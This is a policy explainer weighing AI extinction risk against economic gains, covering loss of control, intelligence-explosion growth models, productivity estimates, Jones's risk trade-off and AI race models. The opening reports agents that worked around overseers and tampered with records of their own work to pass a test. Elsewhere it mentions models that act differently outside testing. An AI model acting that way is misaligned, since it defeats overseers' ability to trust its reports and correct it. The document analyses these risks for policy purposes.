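The July attack gives the premise modest support. The agents replaced the message board they had lost, and Chan and colleagues note that the agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work. The goal of passing a test was enough to make them work around their overseers, and nothing suggests that survival was also a goal.

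Switching off a misbehaving AI system works only if someone notices the problem, knows where the system is running and is willing to stop it. People can usually do this with today's systems, and OpenAI has told two members of Congress that it is developing automated shutdown, according to Bensinger. But OpenAI's responders let a suspicious test run continue in June, and the decision to stop a system would be harder if hospitals and banks depended on it.

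A more capable system might also run outside its developer's control. Chan and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI agents form persistent networks on other people's computers. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who expect extinction generally make the stronger claim that nobody could ever regain control of a misaligned superintelligence. That claim depends on the system being far more capable than humans, and there is no direct evidence for such a gap. MIRI's own proposal for a global off switch assumes that shutdown can work if governments prepare it early enough.

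### How does extinction differ from other disasters?

Losing control of AI would not necessarily kill anyone. Chan and colleagues describe a range of catastrophes that extends, "at the extreme", to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The argument for extinction needs a further step, which is usually that the system would take the land, energy and materials people use in order to use them for something else, even if it did not hate anyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives this account, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

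Killing everyone would also be difficult. Walsh points out that a virus would have to be very deadly and spread very widely, but viruses that spread easily tend to be less lethal. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which a single virus kills everyone, but a weaker one if an AI system already controls factories and laboratories, because it could keep trying.

Philosophers often use a broader term, "existential risk". For Toby Ord, this means a danger that could wipe out everything humanity might still achieve in the long run. The term covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Disempowered people might still live comfortably, but they could no longer overrule the AI systems they lived under, even through elections or courts.

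The distinction matters to governments because most of their methods for managing risk depend on people surviving the disaster. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. Courts can make a company compensate its victims, and the prospect of paying encourages other companies to be careful. Emergency planners keep stockpiles and backups for survivors. None of this works after extinction, so any protection has to be in place before there is proof that it is necessary.

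This reasoning can also justify too much, because almost any restriction may seem worthwhile if everyone's lives are at stake. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that prominent writers on existential risk favour rule by experts at the expense of wider democratic debate. Their worry applies especially to claims that nobody outside an AI company can check.

Many precautions make sense whether the risk is extinction or a disaster that people could recover from. For example, preventing an AI system from shutting down a country's power grid for a month would be reason enough for outside testing and incident reports. The extinction claim matters most for drastic measures, such as the proposed ban on developing superintelligence.

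### From the 2023 statement to the 2026 paper

The idea reached mainstream politics in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in AI. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.

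The statement was easy to sign because it didn't explain how AI might kill everyone, give a date or probability, or propose a policy. Officials could see from it that the worry was respectable, but not what to do about it.

The paper by Chan and colleagues, published on 28 September 2026, is much more specific. Its more than 20 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. They describe an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over improving AI and compresses years of progress into months or less. They expect this to bring medical cures and other benefits sooner, but warn that society might not adapt in time, humans could lose control, and a state or company could gain unchecked power.

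Extinction is a small part of the paper, which hedges throughout and calls its evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. It accepts that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments and supply chains take time. It also accepts that AI might help with safety research. It recommends that governments find out how far companies have automated their research, prepare ways to slow it, and plan for the effects.

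Because company scientists are among those giving these warnings, critics can object that the warnings serve the companies. Warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones. Even the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, advises some skepticism about insiders' predictions because companies gain from hype. It adds that many people outside the companies share the concern.

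Self-interest does not explain the warnings very well. Hinton left Google in 2023, and many of the paper's authors work at universities. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual and safe progress, also said in September that he saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Chan and colleagues propose placing outside auditors in companies and possibly limiting how fast capabilities may grow, which would be unusual proposals if the aim were advertising. They also acknowledge that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except a favourite.

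The objection is stronger against the data than against the argument. Evidence about AI-led research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Governments therefore have good reason to collect their own measurements, but not to ignore the argument.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI could overtake people slowly, so extinction doesn't require an intelligence explosion. An explosion matters mainly to the fourth premise, because it would leave people less time to notice and correct a problem.

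Chan and colleagues use a simple model of how it might happen. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ*

where *λ* measures how much extra labour helps and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A^(λ−β)*. If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement makes the next one come faster. The ratio *λ/β*, which they call *r*, therefore has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

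Estimates from three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so what now takes a year would take five weeks.

That result is fragile. For two of the three areas, the plausible range for *r* includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Past software gains also came while computing power was growing quickly, so the estimates may attribute too much of the progress to software. But they also leave out some kinds of improvement, so the true figure could be higher.

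The calculation also assumes that AI has already automated all the research and that nothing else slows progress. Chan and colleagues list four things that might: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and slow processes such as three-month training runs. If experiments must grow along with the largest models to stay useful, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion.

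Others doubt the growth assumptions. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that they lack adequate support. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that runaway growth, in which progress rises towards infinity as a fixed date nears, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But it also identifies growth that is faster than exponential without running away, which could still be fast enough to overwhelm a regulator. Field's *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that researchers at AI companies and universities are split on the question.

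Anthropic reports that AI led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, with only high-level human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is not independent and is hard to check. OpenAI has classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level.

Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of research. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. According to CSET, such evidence could mean that AI-assisted research is the start of a feedback loop, or that it resembles the switch from paper to spreadsheets, which made people more productive but did not enable spreadsheets to design better ones.

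The 26% figure is consistent with the pace of research not having doubled. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work, and the human half would then be the bottleneck. AI's share could therefore rise for some time with little visible effect and have a large effect later. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion would need but are probably approaching it. As of late 2026, there is good evidence that automation is rapid but little evidence of runaway progress.

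### Can anyone put a probability on extinction?

Some researchers have put numbers on the risk. MIRI quotes Hinton as saying that he would give governments a figure of 10% within 20 years, and on another occasion that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and the physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of losing control within a few decades at well above 50% if development is completely unrestrained, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. These figures cover different events, periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

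They are also personal judgements, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate the risk, as insurers do with house fires. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that the researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that AI systems seeking power pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. The later findings on monitoring give more reason for concern, but the estimates are still guesses.

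Governments often act without a reliable probability, for example when they prepare for a war that has never happened. They need a rough idea of whether the risk is high enough to justify a particular measure. An official who thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand could support incident reporting, since it costs little and helps with smaller accidents too. She would have to think extinction was much more likely to support a long halt to development, which would also delay the medical cures that Chan and colleagues hope for.

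## What is the case for treating AI mainly as an economic opportunity?

Officials who treat AI mainly as an economic opportunity think the most likely mistake is going too slowly. They argue that AI, like electricity, will be useful in almost every industry, so its benefits depend on ordinary firms and public services using it. Every year of delay means lower incomes and, if AI speeds up medicine, more deaths. They add that existing law can handle most of the harm, because fraud, negligence and discrimination are illegal whatever tool someone uses. Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025.

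Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI appears to be what economists call a "general-purpose" technology, meaning one that spreads widely, leads to many further inventions and keeps improving. Michael Barr adds in *What will AI mean for the labour market?* that AI may make research more efficient. But the economist Anton Korinek of Anthropic told Michigan Public, in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), that even amazing AI has no economic effect if nobody uses it.

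The claim about existing law is the weakest part of the argument. Its supporters point to the 1990s. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes how American policy then shielded the internet from regulation and a huge industry grew up. But that policy also protected online platforms from liability, so it is a precedent for exempting an industry from ordinary law rather than relying on it. Critics blame the same protections for some of the damage social media has done. Lawsuits are also slow. California did not sue OpenAI until four months after the Hugging Face attack.

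### Removing barriers or funding industry

People who accept this argument still disagree about what government should do. Those who take the market view say private investors already want to build AI, so government should speed up permits, avoid new rules and stop states from writing their own. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, ask whether disruption to jobs will be large enough to justify new regulation, which puts the burden of proof on those who want the rules.

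In the industrial-policy version, markets will not supply enough chips, electricity or trained workers, so government should pay for them. This approach also appeals because a country that builds data centres without making the equipment sends much of the money abroad. About 75% of the cost of a data centre goes on imported parts, according to TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan contains elements of both versions.

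Private AI investment could exceed $2 trillion worldwide in 2026, according to estimates cited by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and reported in Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026). Public money for data centres might therefore mostly replace money that private investors would have spent anyway. Subsidies are easier to justify where investors can't keep the returns. For example, an employer that pays to train a worker loses the benefit if the worker leaves for another employer.

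A Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to that distinction. Economists, AI experts and others predicted what various policies would do. The economists expected an AI "Manhattan Project", costing about $120 billion a year, to add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, and they expected the same from a programme to retrain workers. These forecasts are guesses about policies nobody has tried.

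### How do economists estimate the gain?

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings on single tasks to the whole economy. If something that makes up 1% of the economy becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.1%. The calculation for AI multiplies four numbers:

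1. AI could affect tasks that make up 20% of the economy.
2. Firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years, which is 4.6% of the total.
3. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each task.
4. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of that work.

*0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066*

Total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, would be 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of about 0.07% a year. Cunningham (2025) records in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* that a 2024 version of the paper put the upper limit at 0.71%, then lowered it to 0.53% because the early evidence came from tasks that were easy to learn.

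Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own numbers into the same formula and got 6.8%, ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs. The largest difference, in the share of the economy that AI could affect, is threefold, but the differences multiply together to produce the tenfold gap.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published through its research institute, has the newest estimates of this kind. It sets out three scenarios for the United States in 2030 (modest, substantial and extreme) but doesn't assign them probabilities.

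| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of the economy's tasks AI can affect** | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| **Share of those for which firms use it** | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| **Saving per task** | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| **Labour's share** | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
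| **Rise in TFP** | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

The scenarios measure savings in logarithms, so a saving of 0.80 means that the cost of a task falls by 55%. GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes investment more profitable, which attracts more capital. By 2030, GDP is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32.4% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing at 15.4% a year by then.

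All three scenarios start from the estimate that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14% of tasks and people use it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. By 2030 that share reaches 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario. The extreme scenario therefore requires the use of AI to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years.

### Where do the very high estimates come from?

Some high estimates come from changing one input. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaces Acemoglu's 27% saving with a 175% productivity gain, extrapolated from experiments with newer models, and estimates a gain of about 20% over ten years. But it leaves out the second step, so it assumes that firms use AI for every task it can affect. It also treats the productivity gain as a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who gets 175% more done cuts the cost of each task by about 64%. With both corrections,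 the ten-year gain would be about 1.7%.

Other economists change the model. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the low estimate leaves out AI's most important effects, such as faster research. This is a fair criticism of any long-range forecast, but the omission may not matter much by 2030. Korinek and colleagues include research and find that it adds less than 1% to labour productivity even in the extreme scenario, because physical experiments slow research down. They call this a lower bound because they omit some of the feedback between research and automation.

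The highest forecasts assume that AI will eventually do nearly everything. In a 2024 simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, using AI to automate all work within 20 years raised growth to about 18% a year and cut wages by about 85%. GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, projects growth of 30% a year by 2035. It also implies that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, more than ten times what private investors may spend in 2026. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

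Most economists expect far less. Those surveyed by Karger and colleagues predicted annual growth of about 2.5% in 2030, half a percentage point above typical official forecasts. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks by 2030 and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with uncertainty ranging from 1% to 7%. They pointed out that factories and power stations take years to build and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

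### What has AI done to the economy so far?

Adoption is growing, but much of it is superficial. A Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues cite found that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% if the calculation gives larger employers more weight. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share, based on the same survey question, had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months.

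Surveys of executives give much higher figures. In one survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The surveys cover different firms and probably define AI use differently. Executives may also be too optimistic about the results. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and found that measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived.

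McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

A study of software by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. This counts against the high estimates of AI's economic benefits, because they assume that savings on a task turn into output.

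Economists disagree about how much AI has raised national productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He thinks firms have finished the costly work of reorganising around AI and are starting to benefit, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, which notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. But *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a few industries account for most of the recent gains and that AI adoption explains little of them. Carollo and colleagues think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

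The formula supports the same conclusion. With the mid-2026 inputs and a saving per task of 0.30 to 0.45, it gives a total gain so far of roughly 0.25 to 0.4%. That is too small to explain Brynjolfsson's jump or to stand out in noisy national statistics.

Economists disagree about how much AI spending itself has added to growth. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, says AI investment added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025, because most of the equipment was imported. The IMF puts the contribution at 0.5 percentage points. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimates 1.3 points for recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. These figures don't measure whether AI is useful, because a data centre counts towards GDP when someone builds it, even if it later stands idle.

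The effect on jobs is also small overall, with a possible exception for young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, concludes that AI may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling. Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difficulty is due to AI.

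Officials who expect rapid growth and those who expect almost no change can both reasonably say that none of this rules out their forecast, because the scenarios for 2030 differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP before mid-2026, and nearly all the divergence comes after 2027. A budget that depends on either forecast would be rash.

Firms are not yet getting much out of the AI models they already have, so restrictions on a few frontier developers are probably not the main thing holding back growth today. Training staff and helping hospitals or small firms reorganise their work would help more at present than easing those restrictions.

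### What does a year of delay cost?

The cost of delay depends on which growth forecast is right. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, a rule that set back everything about AI by exactly one year would leave American GDP at the start of 2030 about 0.4% lower than otherwise in the modest scenario, 3.3% lower in the substantial one and 12.5% lower in the extreme one. Anyone who uses the 12.5% figure is also forecasting that nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) will be unemployed.

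Most rules would delay only some of AI's benefits. An IMF team estimated in 2025 that AI would raise Europe's productivity by about 1% over five years, and that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could remove more than 30% of that gain, or roughly 0.3% of output. The team assumed that the rules would halve AI's reach wherever they applied; it did not measure their effect.

Delaying AI could lose lives as well as income, and only the income can be partly recovered later. If AI makes a treatment available a year earlier, people who would have died in that year survive. In an opinion piece on the conservative site PJ Media, the writer asks whether it would be unethical to refuse to develop AI capable of astonishing medical breakthroughs, but also accepts that a pause in creating new models may be necessary. The piece doesn't estimate how many lives are at stake.

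The moral point is right, but it applies only where the lack of AI is delaying a treatment. A promising drug still has to go through clinical trials, which also delay medicines, because untested ones can kill. Some of the most useful medical AI is also highly specialised. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped researchers but cannot run a company or hack a network. A government could slow the development of frontier models and leave such tools alone, though it would give up any discoveries that only a more general system could make.

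### Who gets the gains?

The extreme scenario would make many people worse off. Cognitive workers' wages would be 11.5% lower than without AI, and overall unemployment would reach 11.9%. Wages in other occupations, such as construction, would be 33.6% higher, but total labour income would hardly change. Nearly all of the increase in GDP would go to owners of capital.

A common reply to worries about job losses is that technology creates new jobs as it destroys old ones. Michael Brickman of the Cicero Institute, a policy group, says AI will create many more jobs than it replaces, according to PJ Media. Historical evidence only partly supports him. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that new tasks for workers roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but grew about half as fast as automation over the next 30 years.

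A better reply is that a richer country can compensate the people who lose. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9% of GDP to cognitive workers would restore their income and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. But 9% of GDP is roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, and no country has made transfers on that scale because of a new technology. Compensation is also much harder if AI replaces people without raising productivity much. In one such case, GDP rises by 7.2%, but restoring cognitive workers' income would use up 84% of the gain.

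The economists surveyed preferred retraining, which 71.8% supported. They expected it to add about 2.76 million people to the labour force if AI progressed rapidly, but gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy.

Concentrated wealth is another problem. If AI progressed rapidly, respondents expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939. Governments could tax some of that wealth, and faster growth would also raise revenue. Officials who respond to worries about inequality by citing the size of the gains therefore have to support taxes and transfers large enough to share them. This is awkward for supporters of the market version, who usually want government to do less.

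### Can growth be very high while the risk stays low?

Forecasts of extremely fast growth and warnings about loss of control both depend on AI becoming able to do much of what skilled people do with little supervision. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90% of its tasks without a worker. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Officials sometimes take such forecasts seriously while treating the warnings as science fiction, but someone who expects that much growth cannot dismiss the danger on the grounds that such capable AI is far away.

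AI could become very capable without producing an economic boom, so slow growth would not show that AI was safe. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), only 5.2% of the variation in the survey's forecasts came from disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Most of it came from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

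Someone who expects high growth and low risk needs a separate reason to think people will stay in control. That reason could be that fairly limited systems will produce the growth. This explanation fits the substantial scenario, in which AI handles 12% of tasks and people still help with a quarter of those. It fits the extreme scenario less well, because firms would have to let AI do most of its work without human help. The AI in that scenario need not be superhuman, but the attack on Hugging Face was carried out by agents that were not superhuman, so limited abilities do not rule out serious risk.

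Another possible reason is that firms won't give important work to systems they don't trust, so developers must make AI controllable before they can sell much of it. That incentive should deal with failures that customers notice. It does less to address models that behave well in tests but differently elsewhere, or damage to people who aren't customers, as happened in July.

Economic models do not show that people will keep control of AI. In slides for a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek describes a much more prosperous human economy "if things go well", and the scenarios for 2030 leave out catastrophic risk altogether. The growth figures in both assume that people keep control.

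## How much risk would the economic gains justify?

Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer every year but might also kill everyone. He made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works, so his results are not forecasts. He also treats humanity as a single decision-maker, so his model leaves out rivalry between countries.

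### Jones's stopping rule

In the model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* each year of ending human life. After *T* years of use, consumption has risen from *c₀* to *c₀e^(gT)*, and the chance that humanity has survived is *e^(−δT)*. Let *u(c)* be the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consuming *c* in a year, with death counting as zero. Society chooses *T* to maximise expected utility:

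*e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))*

One more year of AI brings a probability *δ* of losing everything, which costs *δ × u(c)*. It also raises consumption by a proportion *g*, which is worth *g × c × u′(c)*, where *u′(c)* is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. Society should continue while the gain exceeds the loss and stop when they are equal. Dividing both by *δ × c × u′(c)* gives the rule:

*u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ*

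The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses a typical American value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. That is about six times average consumption of $40,000, so the value starts at 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra money. Population size doesn't affect the rule because it multiplies the gains and losses equally.

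Jones's main example sets *g* at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and *δ* at 1%. The ratio of *g* to *δ* is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. In the table, *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's.

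| Curvature | Value of a year of life | Consumption when society stops | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **γ = 1 (logarithmic)** | 6 + ln *c* | 54.6 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| **γ = 2** | 7*c* − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| **γ = 3** | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the value of life reaches 10 when ln *c* reaches 4, which takes 40 years of 10% growth. The chance of surviving those years is *e^(−0.4)*, or 67%. With a curvature of 2, the value of life reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or 1.57.

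The results differ so much because logarithmic utility has no upper limit. Every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, even for a billionaire, so another doubling can justify taking more risk. With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth would raise it by only a sixth, so it would justify little risk.

Logarithmic utility also implies, strangely, that a safer technology would lead society to take more total risk. If the yearly risk fell to 0.5%, society would run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* puts the measured curvature of utility at around 1.5. With that value, Jones's rule gives about eight years of use and a total extinction risk of nearly 8%, which is much closer to the cautious result. But nobody has observed how people choose when they could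 gain a 55-fold increase in income.

If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is below today's value of life, and society should never start running the AI, whatever the curvature. An official who doesn't know whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2% therefore can't use this model to decide whether to run the AI for decades or not at all.

### What if AI also saves lives?

Jones's second version replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. If society declines it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting for different gains.

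| Prize | γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% growth** | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| **10% growth and half the death rate** | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| **Infinite consumption at once** | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| **Infinite consumption and half the death rate** | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

With a utility curvature of 2, infinite wealth is worth little more than 10% growth. Infinite wealth would raise utility from 6 to 7, which could justify a risk of one in seven if there were no growth otherwise. But after discounting the future, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is only 7.1%.

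Halving the death rate makes a much larger difference because it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra years of life don't diminish in value as extra money does, and they directly offset the chance of extinction. The strongest economic argument for taking risks with AI is therefore that it could improve medicine and help people live longer.

That argument treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones points out that many people would consider extinction worse, since it also ends everything survivors could have continued. He also compares AI now with no AI. If waiting five years would make AI safer, the wait would sacrifice the lives AI could have saved in those five years, not the whole doubling of life expectancy. Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* adds the option to pause for safety work. With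 an error in the code corrected in August 2025, it recommends a pause for some parameter values.

Nick Bostrom, whose work helped to popularise the extinction argument, finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. His conclusion depends on counting only people who already exist. Almost all of them will die within a century without a medical breakthrough, so they have much to gain and comparatively few years to lose.

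Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model, depending on whether AI also extends lives. When AI brings infinite consumption but no medical benefit and curvature is 2, discounting the future less cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more that society values. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation lives longer too. The population also grows faster in that example, but even with a fixed number of births, Jones calculates that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%. These results assume that humanity can't achieve longer lives any other way, which is hard to believe over centuries.

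### How much should governments spend on safety?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. At the same $10 million value of life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the United States' annual GDP per person of about $85,000. For comparison, the country in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

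In his baseline, AI carries a 1% chance of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, or about $13,400 a person each year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. Spending nothing is best when the danger is tiny or money does little to reduce it. For example, if spending were only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best level would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

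None of these results depends on valuing future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population would raise the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, advise governments not to rely on arguments about future generations, because an appeal to all future people can justify extreme sacrifices by those alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that society underinvests in AI safety even if utility is logarithmic.

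The case for spending more on AI safety is stronger than the case for any particular amount. Jones himself told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right amount is. A government that tried to spend 15.8% of GDP would also run out of qualified researchers long before it had spent the money.

### Why do rivals take more risk?

A country in an AI race may accept risks that it would refuse if it could decide for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why with a model in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

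Each team has a random ability between zero and a maximum *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't care which team succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

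Suppose that nobody knows any team's ability and that all the teams start with the same level of safety. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth *s × e*, so the expected gain is *εse/μ*. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The expected cost is therefore *ε/n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

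*s = μ/(en)*

With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team gains from cutting safety, since each still wins half the time, but a team that restored its own safety would fall behind. More teams and more enmity increase the danger in this case. The danger falls if skill matters more than cutting corners.

Information changes the result, sometimes for the worse. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

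| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill matters a lot, rivals are bitter** (*μ* = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
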